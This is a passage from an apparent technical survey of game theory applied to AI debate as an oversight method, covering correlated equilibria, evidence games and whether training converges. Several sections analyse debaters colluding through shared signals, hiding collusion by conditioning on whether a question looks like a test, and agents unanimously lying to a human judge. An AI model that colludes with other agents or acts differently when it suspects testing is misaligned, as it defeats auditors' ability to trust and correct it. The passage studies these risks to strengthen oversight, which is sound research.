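The case for using team-maxmin equilibrium depends on what the debaters can arrange beforehand. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) explains that the original model lets team members talk before play but not during it, so that they cannot correlate. This is a demanding assumption for AI debaters, because a team that can talk beforehand could toss coins then and remember the results, or agree to use some feature of the question as a signal. Iimura also proves that the equilibrium exists in some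 games with infinitely many policies, but the proof requires convex policy sets, which neural networks may not have.

Earlier sections gave reasons for the judge to commit first, but those results involved a single prover. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir find that a leader in a two-player game does at least as well as in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. Their earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), shows that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which is a single number in all but exceptional games. They find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

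The matching game is a simple case where the leader's advantage can disappear, since committing first may lower the judge's payoff from $3/4$ to $1/2$. But the judge can guarantee at most $1/2$ in any order of play, and the extra $1/4$ depends on the debaters having no shared signal. A laboratory that cannot rule out such a signal therefore loses no guaranteed payoff by committing first.

### Cross-examining two provers

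Hammond and Adam-Day extend their single-prover protocol to two provers with the same loss. The provers can agree on a joint policy and a random signal beforehand, but each then talks to the judge separately. The proof system is valid if the two error rates still add up to less than 1 when the judge faces the worst possible pair of provers. According to Theorem 11, for any problem with a valid system of this kind, the valid systems are exactly the approximate judge-led correlated Stackelberg equilibria, in which the judge commits first and the two provers correlate their replies. The judge does not receive the shared signal, and Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition of correlated equilibrium.

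The proof repeats the single-prover argument, treating the two provers as one player who minimises the shared loss. This is stricter than the usual definition, which requires only that no player would gain by disobeying alone. When the judge in the matching game commits to an even mix, the debaters' independent mixing meets the usual definition, although they could double their chance of winning by changing together. The judge would therefore be unwise to count on them mixing independently. Treating the provers as one player is right here because soundness has to hold against joint changes.

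A shared coin gives the provers no advantage against a committed judge. Their success rate with the coin is an average over pairs of fixed plans, one for each prover, and the best of those pairs does at least as well as the average. The judge therefore has little reason to worry about a signal that the provers agreed on before the questions, but messages between them during questioning could help them a lot.

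For example, suppose two provers claim that three points, each linked to the other two, can be coloured red and blue so that linked points differ in colour. This is false, since two of the points must share a colour. The judge picks a point for each prover independently at random and asks for its colour. To pass, the provers must give the same colour if they were asked about the same point, and different colours otherwise.

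A prover that heard both questions could always give acceptable answers. Separated provers have to answer without knowing each other's question. Their best plan is for both to colour the same two points red and the third blue. They fail only when the judge asks the two provers about different red points. This happens for two of the nine possible pairs of questions, so they pass with probability $7/9$. Their chance of passing ten rounds with fresh questions is about 8%, while honest provers with a true claim of this kind always pass.

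Separation also extends what a judge can verify. Hammond and Adam-Day note that two separated provers with unlimited computing power let the judge verify problems in NEXP, rather than only those in PSPACE. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

### When the debaters' rewards are opposed

In a zero-sum debate with a fixed judge, a shared signal cannot change the value of the game. Suppose the signal recommends policies $s$ and $t$ with joint probability $p(s,t)$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the marginals, meaning the separate mixes that each debater follows when one ignores what the other does. If $u$ is debater 1's payoff and $v$ the minimax value, the conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium give

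$$v \;\le\; \max_s u(s,p_2) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_p[u] \;\le\; \min_t u(p_1,t) \;\le\; v.$$

The second inequality holds because debater 1 does not gain by ignoring the signal, and the third because debater 2 does not. All the terms must therefore be equal, so $p_1$ guarantees debater 1 the value and $p_2$ prevents debater 1 from getting more. This means the two marginals form a Nash equilibrium when the debaters play them independently. The same is true of every correlated equilibrium, since each one is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

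The result matters for training because certain learning rules lead the debaters' joint play towards a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains. But only the marginals have to form a Nash equilibrium, and the joint play can look very different from one.

Suppose each debater has three lines of attack that beat each other as in rock, paper, scissors. A signal tells both debaters to use the same attack, choosing each one a third of the time. Every debate is then a draw, and a debater who ignored the signal and always used one attack would still win as often as it lost. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and each debater's mix of attacks, taken separately, is its Nash equilibrium strategy. But a debater who sees its recommendation knows what its opponent will do and could win by switching. A laboratory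 that tested each debater's policy separately would find nothing to exploit, even though every actual debate is a draw.

Correlation can also change what the judge learns without changing the debaters' payoffs. Suppose the truth and a particular lie are equally persuasive, so that every combination of answers gives both debaters an average payoff of zero, and each debater lies half the time. If they choose independently, both lie in a quarter of debates. With a shared signal, both can lie in half of them, and in those debates the judge has no true answer to pick.

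### Collusion

Shared signals are more dangerous when both debaters can gain from an agreement. In the exposure game from the section on fixed judges, giving each debater a bonus of 2 when both stayed silent made mutual silence a Nash equilibrium alongside mutual exposure.

A shared signal lets the debaters switch between both staying silent and exposing each other. Each debater knows that the other will obey the signal, so each does better by obeying it too. A debater told to stay silent gets 2 by obeying instead of 1, and a debater told to expose gets 0 instead of −1. This works however often the signal calls for silence. If it does so on 5% of questions, an auditor who samples debates at random will see the debaters expose each other 95% of the time. If the signal depends on whether a question looks like a test, the auditor may never see the silence.

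One reply is to make the debaters compete so strongly that a debater always gains by breaking an agreement. In the exposure game, cutting the bonus to 0.5 is enough, because no correlated equilibrium then includes silence, whatever signals the debaters share.

To break a collusive agreement, a reward only has to exceed one debater's share of the gain. In the matching game with a shared coin, each debater expects $1/2$ from the deception. If the laboratory pays 0.6 to a debater who admits the fabrication and nothing to its partner, the pair would earn 1 in total by colluding but only 0.6 if one confessed. An analysis that treats them as a single player therefore predicts collusion, but each debater would gain 0.1 by confessing. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players in Adversarial Team Games* (2025) argues more generally that ignoring differences between team members'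 payoffs can make the computed equilibrium unstable. It proposes a "co-opetition equilibrium", in which team members with different payoffs correlate their actions against an adversary.

Competition within the protocol may not be enough if the debaters care about something outside it. For example, if both want a flawed code change to be merged, they may sacrifice reward in the debate to get it, and the game they are really playing is not zero-sum.

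Another response is to separate the debaters. A laboratory can give them different random seeds, word the question differently for each, block messages between them or use different models. In the matching game, this can lower their chance of winning from $1/2$ to $1/4$, but only if the judge can still adapt. Against a frozen judge, both debaters can learn to name log 1 every time, which requires no signal during the debate.

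A laboratory can also look for profitable deviations. In a zero-sum debate, a debater who deliberately ignores its opponent's mistake gives up reward, so a search for its best response should find a better policy. A thorough search that finds none is some evidence against collusion. The search has to consider what a debater could do after seeing the signal, or it would miss agreements like the one in which every debate is a draw. The search could also fail if the model avoids trying the better policy during training.

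Evidence on language models suggests that independence between debaters is a poor default assumption. Research in 2025 found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is greater among more capable models. Language-model agents in simulated markets have also kept prices high without being told to collude. Sellers can all profit from high prices, though, so the market results are more relevant to debaters with partly shared rewards than to zero-sum debate.

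Shared mistakes are a problem even when the debaters are trying to beat each other. Suppose a debater misses 10% of the flaws in its opponent's arguments, and a second debater from an unrelated model, with the same miss rate, reviews the same arguments. If their misses were independent, only 1% of the flaws would get past both. If the second missed half of the flaws that the first missed, 5% would get past both. Stronger competition would not help with these flaws unless it taught the debaters to find them, and a debater that uses the same model to search for a better response is likely to miss them too.

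## Economic models of advocates before a judge: speaking order and the value of commitment

A judge who committed first did better in the trust-or-check game and could select the good equilibrium in the prover-verifier games. But economists have found a large class of games in which commitment does not help the judge. In these games, an informed agent holds verifiable evidence, such as a document or a test result, which it can withhold but cannot forge.

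### Why a promise can be worthless

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) compares two versions of such a game. In one, the judge sees what the agent discloses and then chooses a reward. In the other, the judge commits beforehand to a reward for each possible disclosure. Under conditions discussed below, the two versions have the same outcome.

In their example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean. The professor wants as much as possible, and the dean wants the salary to match the professor's value.

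| Professor's evidence | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 25% | 90 |
| None | 50% | 60 |
| Negative | 25% | 30 |

Suppose the dean cannot commit. A professor with positive evidence shows it and gets 90. A professor with negative evidence hides it, so the dean cannot tell this professor from one who has no evidence. The dean pays each of them their average value, $(0.5 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 30)/0.75 = 50$. If the dean's loss is the squared error in the salary, the average loss is $0.5 \times 10^2 + 0.25 \times 20^2 = 150$.

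A dean who can commit might try to buy the negative evidence. Let $x_0$ be the salary for showing nothing and $x_-$ the salary for showing negative evidence. The professor will show it only if $x_- \ge x_0$, so the dean's problem is

$$\min_{x_0,\,x_-} \; \tfrac12 (x_0-60)^2 + \tfrac14 (x_- - 30)^2 \quad\text{subject to } x_- \ge x_0.$$

The dean would like to pay 60 for silence and 30 for negative evidence, but that breaks the constraint. The dean does best by setting the two salaries equal, which again makes both 50. Paying 55 for negative evidence and 50 for silence would get the professor to disclose, but would raise the average loss to about 206.

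The dean could change the professor's behaviour only by promising to reward bad news, but the dean wants bad news in order to pay the professor less. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends this reasoning to several agents who compete for something the judge allocates, such as departments that each want a new post.

Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent. The dean holds silence against the professor in equilibrium, and also under the best rule the dean could commit to. They conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence. By the same argument, a judge instructed to ignore what a debater leaves out would lose useful information.

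The inference from silence is strongest when the judge knows that the agent has evidence. If every professor had either positive or negative evidence, the judge would infer from a professor's silence that the evidence was negative. Hart and colleagues trace this argument, known as unravelling, to papers by Grossman, Oliver Hart and Milgrom from 1980 and 1981.

The judge in Kovařík and Carey's feature debates does not reason this way. In the example of the plan that passes all ten safety checks, the debater arguing against the plan filled its turns with irrelevant facts. A judge who knew that this debater had seen every result would expect it to reveal any failed check, so she would conclude that the plan was safe even though she had seen only three passes. The failure therefore comes from how the judge updates her beliefs as well as from the limit on the number of arguments.

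### When the agent can show only part of its evidence

Hart and colleagues assume that the agent can reveal everything it knows, but a debate usually has a length limit. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, drop this assumption and let the judge choose only between accepting and rejecting. They prove that if there are finitely many possible situations, every optimal rule is credible, meaning that the judge follows it in some equilibrium without having committed to it.

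In one example, a television producer wants a guest with strong views. A candidate is a hawk or a dove with probability 20% each, a pretender who can sound like either with probability 30%, and ignorant with probability 30%. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a clear view. The producer then makes a mistake only when the candidate is a pretender, which happens 30% of the time.

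Whether the producer would want to follow this rule after the interview depends on what the pretender does. If the pretender always sounded like a dove, most apparent doves would be pretenders, and the producer would reject them. If the pretender chooses between the two views with equal probability, an apparent dove is genuine with probability $0.2/(0.2+0.15) = 4/7$, and the producer is willing to invite them. The rule is credible as long as the pretender voices each view between one third and two thirds of the time.

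The theorem allows bad equilibria. Suppose the producer rejects everyone and would assume that any candidate who expressed a view was a pretender. Candidates then have no reason to speak, and the producer makes a mistake 40% of the time. Commitment rules out this equilibrium, just as it ruled out bad equilibria in the prover-verifier games. So "commitment is unnecessary" means that a good equilibrium exists without commitment, but the judge may still need commitment to reach it.

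*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a judge who gathers the evidence herself. The agent can say anything, and the judge can check one of two facts. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker whose scores in two past jobs, each uniform between 0 and 1, add up to at least 1, but has time to ask only one former employer. If the employer ignores what the worker says, always checks the same job, and hires when that score is at least 1/2, the chance of a mistake is 1/4. If the worker chooses which job to check and is hired when that score is at least 2/3, the chance falls to 1/6, the lowest possible.

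Sometimes the judge can minimize mistakes only by checking at random. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witness statements contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Each statement can take ten values, and all 100 pairs are equally likely. The statements agree in ten of those pairs. The lawyer reports both statements, and the judge tosses a coin to choose which one to check, then accepts the claim if the lawyer reported that statement correctly. If the statements actually agree, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge catches this half the time. The judge therefore makes an average of five mistakes per 100 pairs, compared with at least nine under any rule without a random check.

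The judge does not have to commit to the coin toss. In equilibrium, lying lawyers misreport the first and second statements equally often, so she has no reason to prefer checking either one. In the trust-or-check game, she did need to commit, because each check took effort. Ben-Porath and colleagues warn that their result about commitment does not automatically carry over to models in which checking takes effort.

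### Where the equivalence fails

The dean's promises were useless because all professors wanted the same thing. Hart and colleagues show that commitment can help when professors want different things. Suppose two professors are equally likely, one with no evidence and a value of 60, and one with negative evidence and a value of 30. The first wants the highest salary, but the second wants a salary close to 50, because higher pay brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the dean pays both 45 and is off by 15 each time. If the dean commits to paying 30 for negative evidence and 75 for none, the second professor discloses, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean then pays the second professor exactly the right amount and overpays the first by 15.

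The dean can do even better by paying 35 and 65, or slightly more than 65 to break the tie, so that each salary is off by only about 5. The 2015 working paper gives 70 as the best salary for no evidence, which is correct only if the salary for negative evidence stays at 30.

A third possible verdict can also make commitment valuable. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper has a counterexample that can be read as a product review. With probability 60% the agent has a document proving a defect, and otherwise has nothing to show. The judge can approve the product, restrict it or discard the application, and the agent prefers these in that order. Approving a sound product or restricting a defective one is worth 1 to the judge, approving a defective product or restricting a sound one is worth −1, and discarding is worth 0.

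The best committed rule is to restrict the product if the agent shows the document and to discard the application otherwise. An agent with the document then shows it, and the judge averages 0.6. Without commitment, a judge who expected disclosure would approve any application that came without the document, so the agent would hide it. In every equilibrium the judge averages only 0.2. Hart and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that the judge's payoff rise to a single peak and then fall as the agent's reward increases. Here, a sound product is worth 0 if discarded, −1 if restricted and 1 if approved, so the payoff falls and then rises.

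Osun and Ozbay (2021), in a paper also called *Evidence Games*, tested the equivalence in a laboratory and found that commitment did have value. They show that an aversion to lying can explain their results, and the salary example suggests how. Suppose that hiding negative evidence feels to the professor like a pay cut of 15. Without commitment, the professor still hides it, because silence pays 50 and disclosure pays 30. If the dean commits to paying 55 for silence and 40 for negative evidence, disclosure becomes as attractive as silence, and the average loss falls from 150 to 37.5. Commitment might also have value with a language model that training has made reluctant but still willing to hide things.

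### Speaking together or in turn

In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, the speaking order does not matter. Each department wants to raise the dean's estimate of its own candidate, and the best way to do that does not depend on what the others say. The same strategies therefore remain an equilibrium if the departments report publicly, one after another.

This depends on each agent's private information being independent of the others'. If it is correlated, the judge can use one agent's report to keep another honest, and an agent's best policy then depends on what it expects the others to say. AI debaters who answer the same question often know the same facts, so their information is close to perfectly correlated.

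Suppose two debaters both hold proof of a flaw, and each can show it or stay silent. If one gains from exposure and the other loses, the one who gains will show the proof whether they speak simultaneously or in turn. Now suppose both earn 1 if the flaw stays hidden and 0 otherwise. If they speak simultaneously, there are two pure-strategy Nash equilibria: both stay silent, or both show the proof. The second is an equilibrium because neither debater can hide the flaw once the other reveals it. If they speak in turn, the second speaker will stay silent if the first does, and the first foresees this and stays silent too. Subgame-perfect play therefore leaves only the outcome where the flaw stays hidden, which is worse for the judge.

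Speaking in turn can also help the judge, because a reply can target what the opponent has just said. Glazer and Rubinstein studied a two-party debate in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), and a problem from their 2006 paper shows what a reply can add. Five facts each favour one side or the other with equal odds, and the judge wants to accept the speaker's claim if at least three favour it. The speaker can show only two of them. If the judge accepts the claim whenever she sees two favourable facts, she is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The best rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts the claim only if the speaker shows two favourable facts from the same group. This reduces the errors to 4 cases.

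Now two debaters show one fact each, so the judge still sees two facts. The first debater shows a fact in its favour, and the second wins if it can reply with a fact in its own favour from the following list.

| First debater shows | Facts that count as a reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The first debater wins if some fact favours it and every listed reply to that fact also favours it. It wins wrongly if the only facts in its favour are 1 and 2, or 3 and 4. It loses wrongly if only facts 1, 3 and 5 favour it. These are the judge's only mistakes, so she makes 3 in 32 cases instead of 4.

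If the debaters speak at the same time under this rule, the expected number of mistakes rises to 5. Suppose only facts 1 and 3 favour the first debater, and its opponent needs fact 2 to answer one and fact 4 to answer the other. An opponent who speaks second always picks the right reply, but one who speaks at the same time has to guess and loses half the time. There are six such cases, which add three expected mistakes to the two cases in which the first debater wrongly wins for certain. This comparison uses only one rule, and a different rule might suit simultaneous speech better.

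### Answers in turn: even and odd numbers of agents

In the five-fact example, the debaters' positions were fixed and only their arguments came in sequence. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) lets each agent choose which answer to defend after hearing earlier agents' answers. All the agents know the correct answer. If they agree, the human must accept their answer. If they disagree, each agent presents a piece of evidence for its answer in each of $T$ rounds, and the human afterwards chooses the answer that seems more likely.

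With two possible answers, let $a$ agents defend the true one and $b$ the false one, and let $\pi$ be the probability that the human first gives the truth. Her final log-odds in favour of the truth are

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + T\big[a(1+\lambda) - b\big].$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the extra weight of a piece of evidence for the true answer. With $n$ agents, if $0 < \lambda < 1/n$ and the debate is long enough, the side with more agents wins, and the true answer wins ties. One agent on the winning side, chosen at random, earns 1. Every agent also receives $\epsilon$ if the human is right, so a negative $\epsilon$ means the agents slightly prefer her to be wrong.

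Sornwanee proves that with a small positive $\lambda$ and a small negative $\epsilon$, subgame-perfect play makes every agent truthful if $n$ is even and false if $n$ is odd. Two worked cases with $\epsilon = -0.1$ show why.

With two agents, the second always does best by telling the truth. If the first has told the truth, agreeing gives the second an even chance of selection and a payoff of $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. Disagreeing creates a tie, which the truth wins, and the second gets −0.1. If the first has lied, the second gets 0.5 by joining the lie, but $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ by telling the truth and winning the tie outright. The first agent therefore gets 0.4 by telling the truth and −0.1 by lying, so it also tells the truth.

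**Three agents.** There can now be no tie, and the third agent faces these payoffs.

| Answers already given | Third agent's payoff from truth | Third agent's payoff from lying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two true | 0.23 | −0.10 | Truth |
| One true, one false | 0.40 | 0.50 | Lie |
| Two false | 0 | 0.33 | Lie |

When the first two agents disagree, the third decides the verdict. It shares the win with one other agent either way, so its slight preference for human error makes it lie. The second agent foresees this. If the first agent told the truth, the second earns 0.23 as one of three winners by telling the truth, or 0.5 by lying, because the third agent then lies too. If the first agent lied, the second earns 0.33 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. The second agent therefore always lies, and so does the third. The first agent would be alone if it told the truth, so it lies as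 well, and the human has to accept a unanimous false answer.

With an even number of agents, the last agent can decide the outcome by creating a tie, which the evidence breaks in favour of the truth. With an odd number, the decisive agent chooses between two equally large winning sides, so the sign of $\epsilon$ determines the outcome. Sornwanee's second theorem covers the reverse case, in which falsehood is slightly easier to support but the agents slightly prefer the human to be right. The truth then wins when the number of agents is odd, and falsehood wins when it is even.

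If the three agents announce their answers simultaneously, both unanimous outcomes are Nash equilibria. When all tell the truth, each gets 0.23, and an agent that switched to lying would lose the vote and get −0.1. When all lie, each gets 0.33, and an agent that switched to the truth would get nothing. If the agents speak in turn instead, they all lie.

If each agent expects the others to tell the truth independently with probability $p$, truth is its better choice when

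$$\frac{2p-1}{3} > \frac{p(1-p)}{5},$$

which holds for $p$ above about 57%. So three agents that begin with a strong habit of honesty could stay honest if they answer simultaneously, while the same agents would have reason to lie if they answered in turn and looked ahead.

With two agents, speaking order makes no difference. Each agent does better by telling the truth, whatever the other says, so minimax, Nash, Stackelberg and correlated equilibrium all select truth-telling. This holds as long as the agents value human error at less than half the value of a win. If they value it more, the second agent prefers to join a lie, and the first has reason to start one.

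This result rests on strong assumptions. Any agent can find evidence for any answer in every round, each piece has a fixed strength, and the agents know one another's payoffs. The debate may also have to be very long. If the human starts out 99% sure of the false answer and $\lambda$ is 0.05, two agents need 92 rounds before the truth wins a tie. She also updates as if nobody had selected the evidence she sees. Because she must accept a unanimous answer, she has no defence in the three-agent case, even if she has worked out that all three are lying.

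### What carries over to AI debaters

Some AI debates involve verifiable evidence. A failing test in code review proves that a problem exists, and a quotation can be checked against its source. But a long argument is not verifiable evidence if the judge cannot tell whether it is sound, and debaters can exploit this with obfuscated arguments. A reviewer that finds no bug may also have searched poorly, so its silence doesn't prove that the code is correct. Similarly, the professor may have been silent for lack of anything to show.

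Hart and colleagues' result also requires that the agent wants a higher reward whatever its evidence, and that the judge knows this. Ben-Porath and colleagues relax this requirement. Their result still holds if an employee privately either wants a task or wants to avoid it, but it does not cover an employee who wants something in between, such as a salary close to 50. A laboratory sets the debaters' rewards, so it knows their preferences within the game. But training may leave a model with other aims, and versions of the model with the same evidence could then want different verdicts. The example of the second professor shows that a committed rule can sometimes exploit such differences, but only if the judge knows what they are. In Sornwanee's three-agent game, a preference worth only a tenth of a win changed the outcome from unanimous truth-telling to unanimous lying, and a laboratory could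 easily miss a preference that small.

The assumption that the judge is rational is probably the hardest to meet. A dean who took silence at face value would pay 60 to every professor who showed nothing. The average loss would be 225, compared with 150 for a dean who understood why some professors keep quiet. Committing to pay 50 for silence would bring the loss down to 150 without requiring the dean to reason about anyone's motives. So even where commitment has no theoretical value to a rational judge, a written rule about missing evidence could help a human one, provided that whoever writes the rule has first worked out what to infer from silence.

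## Theorems on learning: why training may never reach any equilibrium

The proofs so far describe what happens at an equilibrium, or what a particular policy can guarantee. They don't show whether training reaches that equilibrium or policy. Even in very simple games, standard training methods can circle an equilibrium forever or move steadily away from it.

Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ to minimise the product $xy$, and another chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. Both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time:

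$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t.$$

If we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ every 100 steps, and the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

With smaller steps, the pair drifts outward more slowly but keeps circling. With infinitely small steps, its distance from the origin stays constant. If the players take turns instead, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$ never changes and the pair stays on an ellipse.

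This game is matching pennies in different units. If $x$ and $y$ measure how far each player's chance of showing heads is from one half, the payoff is $4xy$. A debate can contain the same game. For example, the second speaker in Kovařík and Carey's model has to choose between two answers with equal probability. During training, the second speaker might drift towards one answer, the first would follow, and the second would then switch. A laboratory that stopped training at an arbitrary moment would get a debater with a predictable preference for one answer.

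### Cycling in zero-sum games

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that a large family of learning methods behaves this way. The methods are known as "follow the regularised leader", where the leader is the action with the best record so far, not the player who commits first. Each player adds up what every action $a$ would have earned to date, $Y_a$, and plays the mix of actions that maximises

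$$\sum_a x_a Y_a - h(x).$$

The penalty $h$ discourages the player from putting all its weight on one action. Different penalties give well-known methods, including a form of gradient ascent.

The theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. If both players learn in continuous time, then from almost every starting point they return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The proof tracks a set of starting points as the players learn. The set's volume doesn't change, so the set cannot shrink to a single point. A quantity related to the distance from equilibrium also stays constant, so the set cannot escape to infinity.

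The players gradually abandon any actions that appear in no equilibrium, then cycle among the rest. Apart from trivial cases where the remaining actions all earn the same payoff, they settle down only if the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomises in it. So a debate with one best policy for each side could converge under these methods, but a debate in which a side has to randomise would not.

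A laboratory cannot conclude from low regret that training has settled. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned, on average, by using the best single policy throughout. In the setting that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study, regret falls in proportion to $1/t$ even while the policies cycle. The theorem does not rule out convergence under other methods, some of which do converge in these games.

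### Games that are not zero-sum

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if each player adjusts its policy using only its own payoffs and everyone's current policies. They prove that no smooth uncoupled rule reliably leads to Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games that have exactly one Nash equilibrium.

One of their examples has three players, each of whom chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the next player in a circle. At the only equilibrium, everyone plays heads half the time. A small change to player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability of heads to 52% while leaving the others at 50%. A rule that converges must therefore let player 1 stay at 52% when the others are at 50%. But player 1's rule ignores player 3's payoffs, so it must also let player 1 stay at 52% in the original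 game. The same argument applies to the other two players, and the system cannot be stable if no player's rule corrects that player's own deviations from 50%.

The theorem does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, where a player can infer its opponent's payoffs from its own. Hart and Mas-Colell also point out that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in general games. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies uncoupled rules with a random element, one of which almost certainly converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

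A laboratory that trains all the players knows their rewards, so it could use a coupled learning rule. But ordinary reinforcement learning is uncoupled if each model learns only from its own rewards. The theorem is therefore most relevant when the judge is also learning, or when the debaters have partly shared rewards.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction on what players know. The theorem covers any continuous rule that determines the next policies from the current ones without memory or chance. For one game with three actions per player, no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run behaviour. The earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), gives the details.

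The obstacle is that the equilibria form a closed loop inside a space without holes. Similarly, when the points of a flat disc flow smoothly toward its rim, at least one point in the middle has to stay behind. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, with a tolerance of up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This approximate version still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so it isn't limited to a single unusual game.

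The theorem rules out less than its name suggests because it uses the strictest of several definitions of convergence, one that treats all the equilibria on the loop alike (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*). A rule that picks one equilibrium and moves directly toward it converges from every starting point, even in this game. The loop also cannot occur in a two-player zero-sum game, because the equilibria of such a game form a convex set.

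### Convergence that is too hard to compute

The rule "head straight for an equilibrium" requires the player to know where one is. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast method for finding it. The same is true of approximate equilibria if the required accuracy increases with the size of the game. But this hardness only rules out reaching equilibrium quickly in every game, so a rule that is easy to follow at each step could still reach one after an extremely long time.

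Biggar and colleagues therefore ask how hard it must be to compute a single step. For the straight-line rule, one step reveals the line on which the equilibrium lies. They prove that finding an equilibrium on a known line is easy, so computing even one step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that any rule that converges in all games has steps that are hard to compute, unless all PPAD problems are easy. The conjecture is open, and they show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

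They do prove a related result about measures of progress. Suppose a learning rule comes with a number that falls at every step until the players reach equilibrium, as a training loss is supposed to. If the rule works in every game, the rule and the number cannot both be easy to compute unless the complexity class PPAD equals CLS, a class it contains. So it is unlikely that anyone will find a loss curve that tracks progress towards Nash equilibrium in all games, though particular games may have one.

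Some researchers replace Nash equilibrium with a description of the policies that learning leads to. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose using the sets of policies to which a learning process keeps returning, allowing for tiny errors. Biggar and colleagues propose the attractors of a standard learning rule, which are sets of policies that players starting nearby approach and then stay in. For a debate, we would then need to know how often the agents tell the truth as they move around an attractor. That would depend on the learning rule and the starting point as well as on the protocol. Whether anyone can compute attractors efficiently is another open problem.

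### What low regret guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret is enough to make the players' average policies safe. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the mixtures of all the policies that each player held during training, and $\bar u$ player 1's average payoff. If each player's regret is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) \le \bar u + \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \min_y u(\bar x,y) \ge \bar u - \epsilon.$$

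So if both players used their average policies, neither could gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching. This is the approximate version of the earlier result that the marginals of a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

When a protocol has an honest policy that works against every opponent, its guarantee does not depend on reaching an equilibrium. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest A would have won at least 60% of true claims against whatever opponents appeared during training, so if A's regret on true claims is at most 0.05, A must have won at least 55% of them on average. Likewise, if B's regret on false claims is at most 0.05, A won at most 45% of those. Both bounds hold even if the debaters cycle throughout training.

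Low regret guarantees much less when the debaters' interests are not opposed. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result showing that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are always worse than some alternative. Debaters can also collude and still have low regret. In the exposure game with a bonus of 2, two debaters who always stay silent have no regret, because each would have earned only 1 by exposing the other.

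In the trust-or-check game, by contrast, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. If the judge and the agent both have vanishing regret, their average payoffs therefore approach 1.5 and 1, even if their strategies keep cycling.

### What an average policy means for a deployed model

An average over training is easy to define but awkward to deploy, because it is a mixture of policies rather than a network with averaged weights. Suppose a network with a single weight gives true answers only when that weight is above 1 or below −1. Saved versions with weights of 2 and −2 both give true answers, but a network with the average weight of 0 does not.

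To deploy the mixture itself, a laboratory could save many versions of each debater, called checkpoints, and choose one at random for each debate. The laboratory must draw the two debaters' checkpoints independently and, as with any mixed policy, keep the choices hidden until the debate is over. Training a larger network to imitate the mixture would avoid storing the checkpoints, but the imitation adds errors.

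If the model will only answer questions, the laboratory could choose a stopping time at random before training begins. The final model is then a random draw from the training checkpoints, so its expected error rate is the average over training. It could still turn out badly, because an average error rate of 5% allows up to 10% of checkpoints to be wrong half the time. If the laboratory instead trains until its budget is spent, the last checkpoint could be one of these.

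Averages also hide what users experience when a laboratory keeps retraining models that are already in use. A code-writing agent could cheat often one month and rarely the next while the average stays acceptable.

Even the average position can move away from the equilibrium if the step size stays fixed. In the $xy$ game, players who start at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium are 1.64 away after 100 steps, although their average position is only 0.26 away. After 1,000 steps of the same size, the players are about 145 away and their average is 1.45 away. The usual guarantees for learning in discrete steps avoid this by requiring the steps to shrink as training goes on.

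### Methods whose last policy converges

Other methods bring the last policy to equilibrium as well as the average. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, then goes back and uses those gradients for the real step. In the $xy$ game, this gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,(y_t + 0.1\,x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,(x_t - 0.1\,y_t).$$

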